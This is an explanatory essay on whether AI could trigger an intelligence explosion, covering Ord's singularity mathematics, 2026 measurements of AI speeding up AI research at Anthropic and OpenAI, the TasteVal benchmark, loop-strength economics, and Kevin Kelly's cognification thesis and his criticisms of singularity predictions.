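Suppose each generation adds A² to its capability A, starting from A = 1. In a continuous model with time measured in years, capability reaches infinity after one year. If each generation instead takes a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. By the fifth year it is doubling about every 34 days on average, but it remains finite in every year. However large the gains, a rule of this kind can produce a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

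Ord proves that a true singularity requires two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Capability must also rise past every finite level as the generations go on, though the gain from each generation can shrink.

Infinitely many generations can finish by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the generation time still approaches zero, but the total grows without limit. More than 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but only finitely many finish by any given date.

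In Ord's simple version of Solomonoff's story, computing speed doubles after two years of work. The AI researchers running on those computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite at year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because a factory needs at least three months to make new chips.

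| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a minimum of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | – | 256 |
| 5.75 | – | 4,096 |

The two versions are identical until year 3.75, when speed is 16 times its starting level, so an observer could not tell them apart before then. After that, speed in the version with a minimum doubles four times a year, or grows 16-fold annually. This growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite.

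The distinction between singular and merely very fast growth can also mislead in practice, because growth without a singularity can be more worrying than growth with one. Ord compares two processes, where n is the number of the generation. The first multiplies its capability, A, by 2^A each generation, with generation times of 1/n. The second adds only 1/n each generation, with generation times of 1/n^1.01. Only the second has a singularity. But if the times are in years and both start at a capability of 1, the first passes a 600-digit number soon after year 2, while the second has gained only about 69 by year 50 and reaches its singularity after about a century.

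Rising growth rates don't show that a singularity is coming. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every date. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. An exponent above 1 over a limited range would still be some evidence for an explosion, but it wouldn't show what happens outside that range.

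### What would stop it

Ord doubts that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements take seconds, such as changing the software that directs an AI agent. But an agent that keeps rewriting this software without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of useful changes. Improving how a new model is trained takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. AI might greatly shorten these times, but each probably has a minimum.

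There may also be a ceiling on capability itself. Ord lists several places where it could lie:

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems.
- Energy and matter are limited, and spreading beyond the Solar System to get more would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm.
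- Training data leave out a lot, including knowledge that people never put into words.
- The design of the first self-improving system may cause it to stall before any of these limits matter.

Advocates sometimes assume that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence. If it stopped earlier, the resulting intelligence might be well above human level but far from all-knowing, and different explosions could end at different levels.

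Ord thinks a combination of the two kinds of limit is plausible. In this scenario, AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. Automation then shortens the generation time, which makes growth faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as capability nears its ceiling. The whole path is an S-curve, though its middle would look like an approaching singularity.

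### What units does intelligence have?

All of these models need a number for A, but researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence. Even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favour. If a program gains 400 points every five years, its rating grows linearly but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. Chollet's claim that science progresses only linearly likewise depends on what he counts. Chalmers conceded that almost any measure on which his own argument succeeds has a rescaled version, such as its logarithm, on which it fails. He replied that the measure must fit people's ordinary sense of what far greater intelligence means.

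A true singularity is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Switching between the two can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't create or remove that kind of singularity.

Some changes of scale can make finite progress look infinite. If a system's error rate falls from one task in 100 to one in 1,000 and finally to zero, the average number of tasks between errors goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while accuracy only rises from 99 percent to 99.9 percent to 100 percent. Ord gives the same warning about the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, which rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the model might still be worse than people at learning or creative work.

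### From smarter software to faster technology

For an explosion in AI capability to produce new medicines or materials, AI researchers would also have to work on problems outside AI. Solomonoff imagined a scientific community 100 times as large as in 1985 and concluded that it might produce a century's inventions in a year. He asked readers to picture relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers all arriving at once.

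In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a more cautious version of this claim. They argue that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and that a century's progress could take only a few years. This does not require a mathematical singularity. Ord notes that if AI research ran at ten times its human pace, it would make a decade of progress every year, and the same speedup across all research would fit a century of progress into a decade.

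William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry mainly about how little time people would have to make decisions. New weapons, AI-supported dictatorships, a race for resources in space and the question of what people owe to digital minds could all arise within a few years of one another. They argue that even if people make AI safe, they can't leave every other problem to it, because some choices would have to be made before AI could help and would be hard to reverse.

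How fast technology in general could advance depends on how much of research is thinking. If a tenth of a typical project's time cannot be shortened, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast. If the share is a fifth, the limit is five times, and a century of progress would still take twenty years. AIs doing research could reduce the share that cannot be shortened by simulating some experiments, running others in parallel and choosing them better. But a trial that has to show whether a drug still works after five years must run for that long.

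## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Whether AI sets off an intelligence explosion depends on how much it speeds up AI research and how quickly that research gets harder. For decades people could only guess at both. In the autumn of 2026, better measurements of the speed-up came from an outside evaluator working inside Anthropic, from OpenAI, and from a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts. They suggest that recursive self-improvement has begun, but it need not lead to an explosion.

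### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the evaluation group METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

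In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The estimate depends on which models METR included and how it analysed the benchmarks.

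| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how its designers spaced the scale.

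METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the 0.9 gain is 0.72. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was nevertheless confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

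Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic chose to publish less about the speed-up in its August risk report than it wrote in the private version. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR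 was right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

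### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI tracked several measures of its research, including its own version of the ECI and how often AI completed individual tasks. In October, its AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026).

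Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks writing complex inference code, which runs a model once it is trained. The article also reports that the cost reached $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

An agent's success rate doesn't translate directly into a speed-up, because researchers also spend time setting and checking its tasks. Suppose this takes half an hour for a task that a researcher could do in three hours, and the researcher must redo every failed task by hand. With a success rate of 23 percent, the average task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time, so the agent saves almost no time. With 46 percent, it takes 2.1 hours, and the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. Small gains in reliability can therefore matter a lot once agents become worth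 using. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the percentages probably don't describe research as a whole.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully after four to eight hours of work had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but progress does not necessarily increase in proportion to the number of experiments.

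### Choosing experiments

Researchers also need judgement about which experiments to run. The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement separately from programming. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. The eight tasks include selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, within a limit of five days.

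Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They had the same coding assistant and limits as the models, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for the models.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match an expert's result from 40 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months since then.

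The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no acceleration. Models were reaching a good result much sooner, but their ability to go beyond it was not improving any faster. The gain in efficiency is valuable to a laboratory that is short of chips, but it would help less with a problem that nobody can solve yet.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to check 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Many combined or modified published methods, but none had a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, which weakens this evidence against the models, because the tasks may not require invention.

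The comparison favours the models in other ways. Every task has a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though the experts had worked with the score visible and four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The strongest experts were also better at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. Nobody in the test had to decide which problems were worth solving, which may be the hardest part of research.

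### Why a speed-up is not yet a loop

Suppose a company gives its researchers an AI model that doubles their output, and the model never improves. Progress runs at twice the old pace for a while, then slows as the easy ideas run out. The speedup can sustain itself only if the extra progress makes AI better at research quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a test. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In the standard growth equation, this means an exponent above 1. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

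- the percentage gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms, in the long run, from 1 percent more research effort
- the increase in effective research effort from more capable AI
- the increase in AI capability from more efficient algorithms.

If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors calculate that this requires each one-point rise on the ECI to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

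Over a ten-point rise, research would need about four times as much effort to keep the same pace (1.15¹⁰), but AI would supply only about 2.4 times as much (1.09¹⁰). A laboratory with fixed staff and chips would therefore slow down. Real laboratories keep adding both, so Anthropic could double its pace even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call their figure a rough calculation and think the loop is getting stronger.

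A loop that passes the test might later fail it. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient but can't improve the other, the total computing power needed falls to 55 percent, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if the first process needed no computing power, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of research than with others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end when the parts that AI helps less become the bottleneck. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at well-specified problems such as making code faster but not at most of the work that people pay for. METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out.

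### How quickly does AI research get harder?

The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, the source of the 18-fold fall in chip-research productivity mentioned earlier. They found that steady progress took ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors. But the study covers human researchers working on products that could not do research themselves, so it does not show whether AI can supply researchers faster than research gets harder.

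Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked the same question about AI software in a 2025 paper for Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues cite that paper and other work on the history of software as evidence that software progress does not sustain itself without an additional feedback loop. As in Jones's equation, growth fades if the number of researchers stays fixed, so an explosion would require the software to do research too.

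Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct way to measure the return to research, the first of their three quantities. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Effort includes people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending.

The method is simple, but the data are poor. Published estimates of efficiency growth include threefold a year for the first stage of training, and 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply returns to research of 1, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively (calculated with logarithms, because these are rates of compound growth). The choice of estimate can therefore double the apparent strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

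Their estimate also leaves out improvements in choosing experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn add from their own results. On TasteVal, efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the ECI, so each point is equivalent to about 15 percent more computing for experiments. With this gain included, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

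Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Project's model. This raised from 51 to 88 percent the probability that better choice of experiments alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. They describe both exercises as naive extrapolations, because real AI research uses far more than one chip and seldom gives results so quickly. But the exercises show that the 9 percent estimate may be missing something important.

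### The sceptics' calculations

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, gives a much lower estimate. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a present strength of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors’ 9 percent, against the required 15 percent, implies 0.6. In his chart of the loop, Naam credits a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all his co-authors belong.

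A weak loop, with strength s below 1, still speeds up progress. Each 1 percent of progress from adding people and chips leads to a further s percent from better AI, which leads to s² percent more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − s) percent. In the long run, AI therefore multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − s), as long as the number of people and chips keeps growing at the same rate.

| Strength of the loop | Productivity gain per ECI point | Long-run growth rate, compared with no loop |
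|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Naam, low end) | 1.5% | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 (Naam, high end) | 3% | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 13.5% | 10 times |
| Above 1 | Above 15% | Keeps rising |

METR's figures imply that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI's help, which would require a loop strength of about 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's estimate but well short of 1. The comparison is rough, since METR measured about a year of progress and the formula describes the long run. But a strength below 1 could still transform AI research. At 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast as without the loop, though it would stop speeding up if the company stopped adding people and chips.

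The strength is the product of three uncertain quantities, so moderate disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the result. If one person's estimate of each quantity is 1.6 times another's, their answers differ about fourfold. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

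Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report appeared less than six weeks later and makes that argument much harder to defend. The report doesn't affect his other arguments, which include that agents automate only short stretches of research and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Smith (2026) summarises these in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

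The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted in November that progress had accelerated but found, according to Smith, that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

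Suppose, for illustration, that the first unit of progress costs $1 billion and each later unit takes 15 percent more effort than the one before. Without any help from AI, the tenth unit costs about $3.5 billion and the twentieth about $14 billion. If each unit makes research 9 percent more productive, the cost rises by only 5.5 percent per unit. If the productivity gain is 15 percent, the cost stays the same. If the gain is larger than that, the cost falls, and a company with a fixed budget makes faster and faster progress.

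The costs that Garicano and Imas studied already include whatever help AI has given. If those costs are still rising, the loop has probably been too weak to sustain itself. But dollar spending is an imperfect measure of effort. If several companies compete for the same researchers and salaries double, the cost of progress rises even though the research is no harder. Cunningham and colleagues would therefore adjust spending for the changing prices of chips and staff, but no suitable price index exists. Companies in a race also duplicate one another's experiments, which raises the cost of progress too. And an average over several years can hide the effect of the most capable agents, which are new.

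### Mathematics and unreleased models

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly, as AI's ability in mathematics did. In a passage Smith quotes, Patel says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that by the autumn of 2026 an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, where progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. Computers can also check the results of AI research, so models can practise thousands of times. Patel adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as humans.

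The evidence fits what he says about checking. The best models in TasteVal beat experts at tasks with a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn retested two models without such a score, the models' efficiency fell by about half. But a computer can check a finished proof without a new experiment, while a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Finding out can take weeks and thousands of chips. Some AI research is therefore much more like mathematics than the rest.

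Patel's comparison is also about how good AI will become at research, while the sceptics' argument is largely about how quickly the research gets harder. Both could be right, because AI that became better than the best human researchers might bring an enormous burst of progress and then use up the ideas within its reach.

Another reply to the sceptics is that public data lag behind what laboratories see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. He thinks recent unreleased models rule out that reading, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that companies run their own models with far more computing power than customers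 can.

The lag is real, but the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's confidence interval. The reactions of informed people are stronger evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. So the people who saw the private data were not just confirming what they already believed. But unpublished evidence can't settle the dispute for anyone else, and an acceleration that sceptics missed could still come from a loop with a strength below 1.

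### The measurement that would decide it

Both sides need to know how much more research the same people and chips produce each time AI improves, and how much more research each further improvement takes. Cunningham and colleagues say that arguably the most important empirical task in this area is to track the resulting strength of the loop and estimate when it might cross 1. They ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The generation time would still affect how fast a self-sustaining loop ran, but not whether it sustained itself.

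A laboratory could also run an experiment in which comparable teams get the same chips and problems but use AI models ten points apart on the ECI. If the 15 percent threshold is right, the newer model would have to make its team about four times as productive as the older model's team for the loop to sustain itself. A productivity ratio of about 2.4 would match Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, and one of 1.2 to 1.3 would match Naam's. The problems would need to include choosing a research direction and testing ideas on large models, because a result from quick coding tasks alone might reflect a growth spurt. For the same reason, the laboratory would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

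## Kevin Kelly's cognification

Kevin Kelly expects machine intelligence to transform the economy by becoming cheap and spreading into everything. His forecast hardly depends on whether AI research speeds itself up.

### From "ai" to "cognifying"

In 2009 the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. Kelly's (2009) answer, in *A New Kind of Mind*, was cheap AI, available wherever electricity is. He cared more about how widely AI spread than how clever it was, and thought a very small amount of intelligence would make an existing process much more effective. He expected people to apply AI to cancer research, but thought the real disruption would come from putting it into vending machines, shoes and tax returns.

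At that time Kelly expected a single intelligence on the web that would learn from everyone who clicked a link. The more people used it, the more it would learn, and the more they would use it. This feedback loop depends on users, so a search engine can improve through it for years without designing anything. The loop in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design machines.

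Kelly developed the idea in an October 2014 article for *Wired*, "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World". The breakthroughs were cheap parallel computing on graphics chips, huge collections of data, and better algorithms for neural networks. He now compared AI to a cloud computing service that customers would rent as much as they needed and hardly notice. The technologist Wladawsky-Berger (2014) placed Kelly, like himself, "firmly in the AI-as-a-tool camp". The article used the verb "cognitize". By 2016 Kelly had changed it to "cognify", and the second chapter of his book *The Inevitable*, titled "Cognifying", presented the same three breakthroughs.

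In a video for Big Think, Kelly explained that to "cognify" things is to make them smarter, and that this would happen to "anything that we have already electrified". Cognification therefore means adding cheap machine intelligence, supplied like a utility, to products and processes that mostly run on electricity already.

In his 2016 TED talk *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly gives the example of a farmer's hand pump that becomes an electric pump and then a "smart pump". The table adds the intermediate stages, which people often confuse with cognification.

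| Change | What happens to the electric pump |
|---|---|
| Automation | A float switch starts the motor when the tank runs low. |
| Digitisation | A meter turns flow and vibration into numbers that a computer can store. |
| "Smart" device | The farmer reads the numbers on a phone and can start the pump from the house. |
| Cognification | A model that has learned from thousands of pumps recognises a failing bearing and chooses the cheapest hours to pump. |

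The float switch follows a rule that an engineer wrote, and the phone app leaves every judgement to the farmer. The cognified pump makes judgements that nobody wrote a rule for. Kelly doesn't make these distinctions himself, and under them many products sold as "smart" would count as cognified and many wouldn't.

### The argument in four steps

Kelly argues that intelligence becomes cheap, that a little of it improves most processes, that suppliers sell it over a network, and that firms then compete by adding it to whatever they make. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

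In his TED talk, Kelly said that Google was already selling AI at six cents for 100 requests. At that price, a pump that sent a request every ten minutes would make 52,560 requests a year and cost about $32. If the pump used $200 of electricity a year, the AI would have to save 16 percent of it to pay for itself, before the cost of sensors and installation. One request an hour would cost about $5 a year. Cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile, but it can't help where sensors are the main expense or where the AI controls the pump no better than a float switch would. Kelly supports his claim that a little intelligence improves most processes with examples, which don't show that it improves most of them.

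The network matters because Kelly expected an AI to improve as more people used it. In 2014 he concluded that two or three large suppliers would dominate. Leyden reports in *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI* that by 2025 Kelly hoped instead for many small AIs, including ones in robots that didn't depend on a big company. If small models running inside the product turn out to be good enough, intelligence could still spread everywhere, but it will be less like electricity from a power station and more like a motor, which a manufacturer buys once and builds in.

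Kelly's formula for the next 10,000 start-ups was to "take x and add AI". But if every maker of farm pumps rents the same AI, none of them will have an advantage over the others for long. Farmers may get better pumps for the same money, or the AI supplier may keep most of the gain. Rapid adoption would not by itself show that the adopters were making money.

### Work, business and identity

Kelly treats a job as a bundle of tasks. He argues that machines will take the tasks that people can measure by productivity, and people will keep the ones that are inefficient by nature, such as science, exploration, art and human relationships. He also expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys and people's pay to depend on how well they work with it.

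Kelly's main example of partnership between humans and AI is out of date. In 2016 he said that the best chess player in the world was a team of a human and an AI, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. His choice of science as work for humans was also risky. Science is full of failed experiments, as he says, but a machine that runs fewer of them has an advantage. In the TasteVal benchmark, the best AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, at least on tasks with a clear score.

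Kelly expects large companies to struggle with AI because they would have to reorganise their work around it. He told Peter Leyden that a new generation of companies built around AI may take a decade or more to work out how to do that. He was confident that millions of new jobs would appear but admitted he couldn't list them.

In 2014, Kelly thought the greatest benefit of AI would be its effect on human identity. Each time a machine masters something people thought only humans could do, they have to reconsider what makes them human, and he expected this to continue for decades. He also thought suppliers would advertise their best AI as free of consciousness, because people would not want a car, for example, to worry about its career. In 2025, he predicted that engineers would soon give robots emotions, because people respond to them, and a form of pain, to keep damaged robots from damaging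 themselves further.

### Thinkism

Kelly has argued against the singularity since at least his 2006 exchange with Kurzweil. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium, he accepted that an AI smarter than people might well appear by 2045, but said "not much" would happen the day after.

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run the experiments and wait for the cells to grow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly later added that simulations don't remove the problem. They run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and researchers have to check against reality that the missing part didn't matter.

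Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives thinking a much larger role. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) called intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He thought that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He counts the ability to make ideas happen as part of energy, so he doesn't claim that thought alone is enough, but he expects the practical obstacles to be overcome quickly.

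Kelly was mocking a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and has the parts for nanotechnology delivered two days later, and his argument refutes that timetable. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately by 2020, illustrates both sides of the dispute. It made an enormous number of laboratory measurements unnecessary, but it had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

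The argument is weaker against predictions of a slower acceleration. Intelligence can't shorten an experiment on living cells, but it can reduce the number of experiments needed. If developing a treatment takes ten six-month experiments, one after another, a researcher who can rule out six of them in advance finishes in two years instead of five. The TasteVal result suggests that AI can already do this for some AI research.

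Thinkism is also more of a fallacy in some fields than in others. In mathematics, thinking is most of the work, and AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI research lies between mathematics and biology. Kelly is right that better AI requires experiments as well as thought, but these experiments run on computer chips and don't have to wait for cells to grow.

### Five assumptions about superhuman AI

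Kelly widened his attack in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Kelly argued that the fear of a takeover by superhuman AI rests on five assumptions for which there was no evidence:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
3. They can make human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
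5. Once superintelligence exists, it can solve most of our problems.

Kelly rejected the idea of "smarter than people", arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale, and a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns. The New Atlantis praised him for exposing a "false reification", the mistake of treating intelligence as one thing. Kelly had used the phrase "smarter-than-human" in 2008, but now called the concept meaningless.

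Superhuman intelligence can still be defined without a single scale if it means being better than everyone at every intellectual activity, as Good intended. Kelly argued that no single machine will achieve this, just as no machine beats an average person at every physical activity. AI in 2026 partly supports his view, because models that outperform experts at some research tasks still fail at others. But an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities used in AI research, so a machine could design its successor while still being bad at unrelated tasks.

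Kelly argues against general-purpose AI on the grounds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. In 2014 he predicted that, for the next ten years, 99 percent of the AI people dealt with would be narrow specialists that could, for example, translate but do little else. Specialised systems did remain common, but by 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots in which one model translated, programmed and answered medical questions. He was right that specialists still have an advantage. A chess program still beats a general language model at chess and costs far less to run. But the general model can call up the chess program, so users don't have to choose between them.

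Kelly's argument about silicon starts from a result in the theory of computing that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Real machines have neither, so what they can do in time depends on what they are made of. Kelly concluded that thought very like ours would need tissue very like ours, and that it would be cheaper to make a human. A reader in Boing Boing's discussion thread *Kevin Kelly* objected that computing costs have kept falling for decades. Kelly's own comparison with flight suggests a better reply. Aeroplanes outfly birds without flapping their wings, and an AI likewise needs only to get the results. The best model in TasteVal got them far more cheaply than the experts, and its score didn't depend on whether it thought like them.

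Kelly pointed out that no known physical quantity is infinite, and asked why humans might not already be at the maximum of intelligence. But the limit could be far above human intelligence, and Good's argument doesn't require intelligence to be infinite. Machines have passed the best people tested at Go, and now at choosing some kinds of experiment, so the limit is higher than human ability in at least those activities.

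Kelly's strongest claim in 2017 was about exponential progress. He asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was doubling at regular intervals, and none had any. Kurzweil replied that each further "level" of ability requires exponential improvements in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive linearly. Kelly saw this as almost the opposite of an explosion. He therefore expected "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", meaning a burst of new kinds of mind.

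Kelly's claim of "zero evidence" is no longer accurate, because TasteVal found that the efficiency with which leading models choose experiments has doubled at regular intervals. His point about rising costs has held up better, since economists still find that each unit of AI progress takes more spending than the last.

Kelly admitted he could be wrong and put the chance of an AI singularity above zero. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern city planning. The comparison assumes the risk is small. Astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, but no similar record exists for superhuman AI.

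### Kelly in 2025 and 2026

Kelly now prefers to speak of "AIs", in the plural. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted on The Technium in 2025, he compared them to machines. Governments have separate rules for aeroplanes, toasters and X-ray equipment rather than one set for "the Machine", and he wants separate rules for AIs that drive cars and AIs that answer questions. This is sensible for many risks, but thousands of products can use the same general model, and a flaw in it would affect them all.

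Having many AIs also does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Like Kelly, they describe many minds, but they expect these minds to produce the next intelligence explosion.

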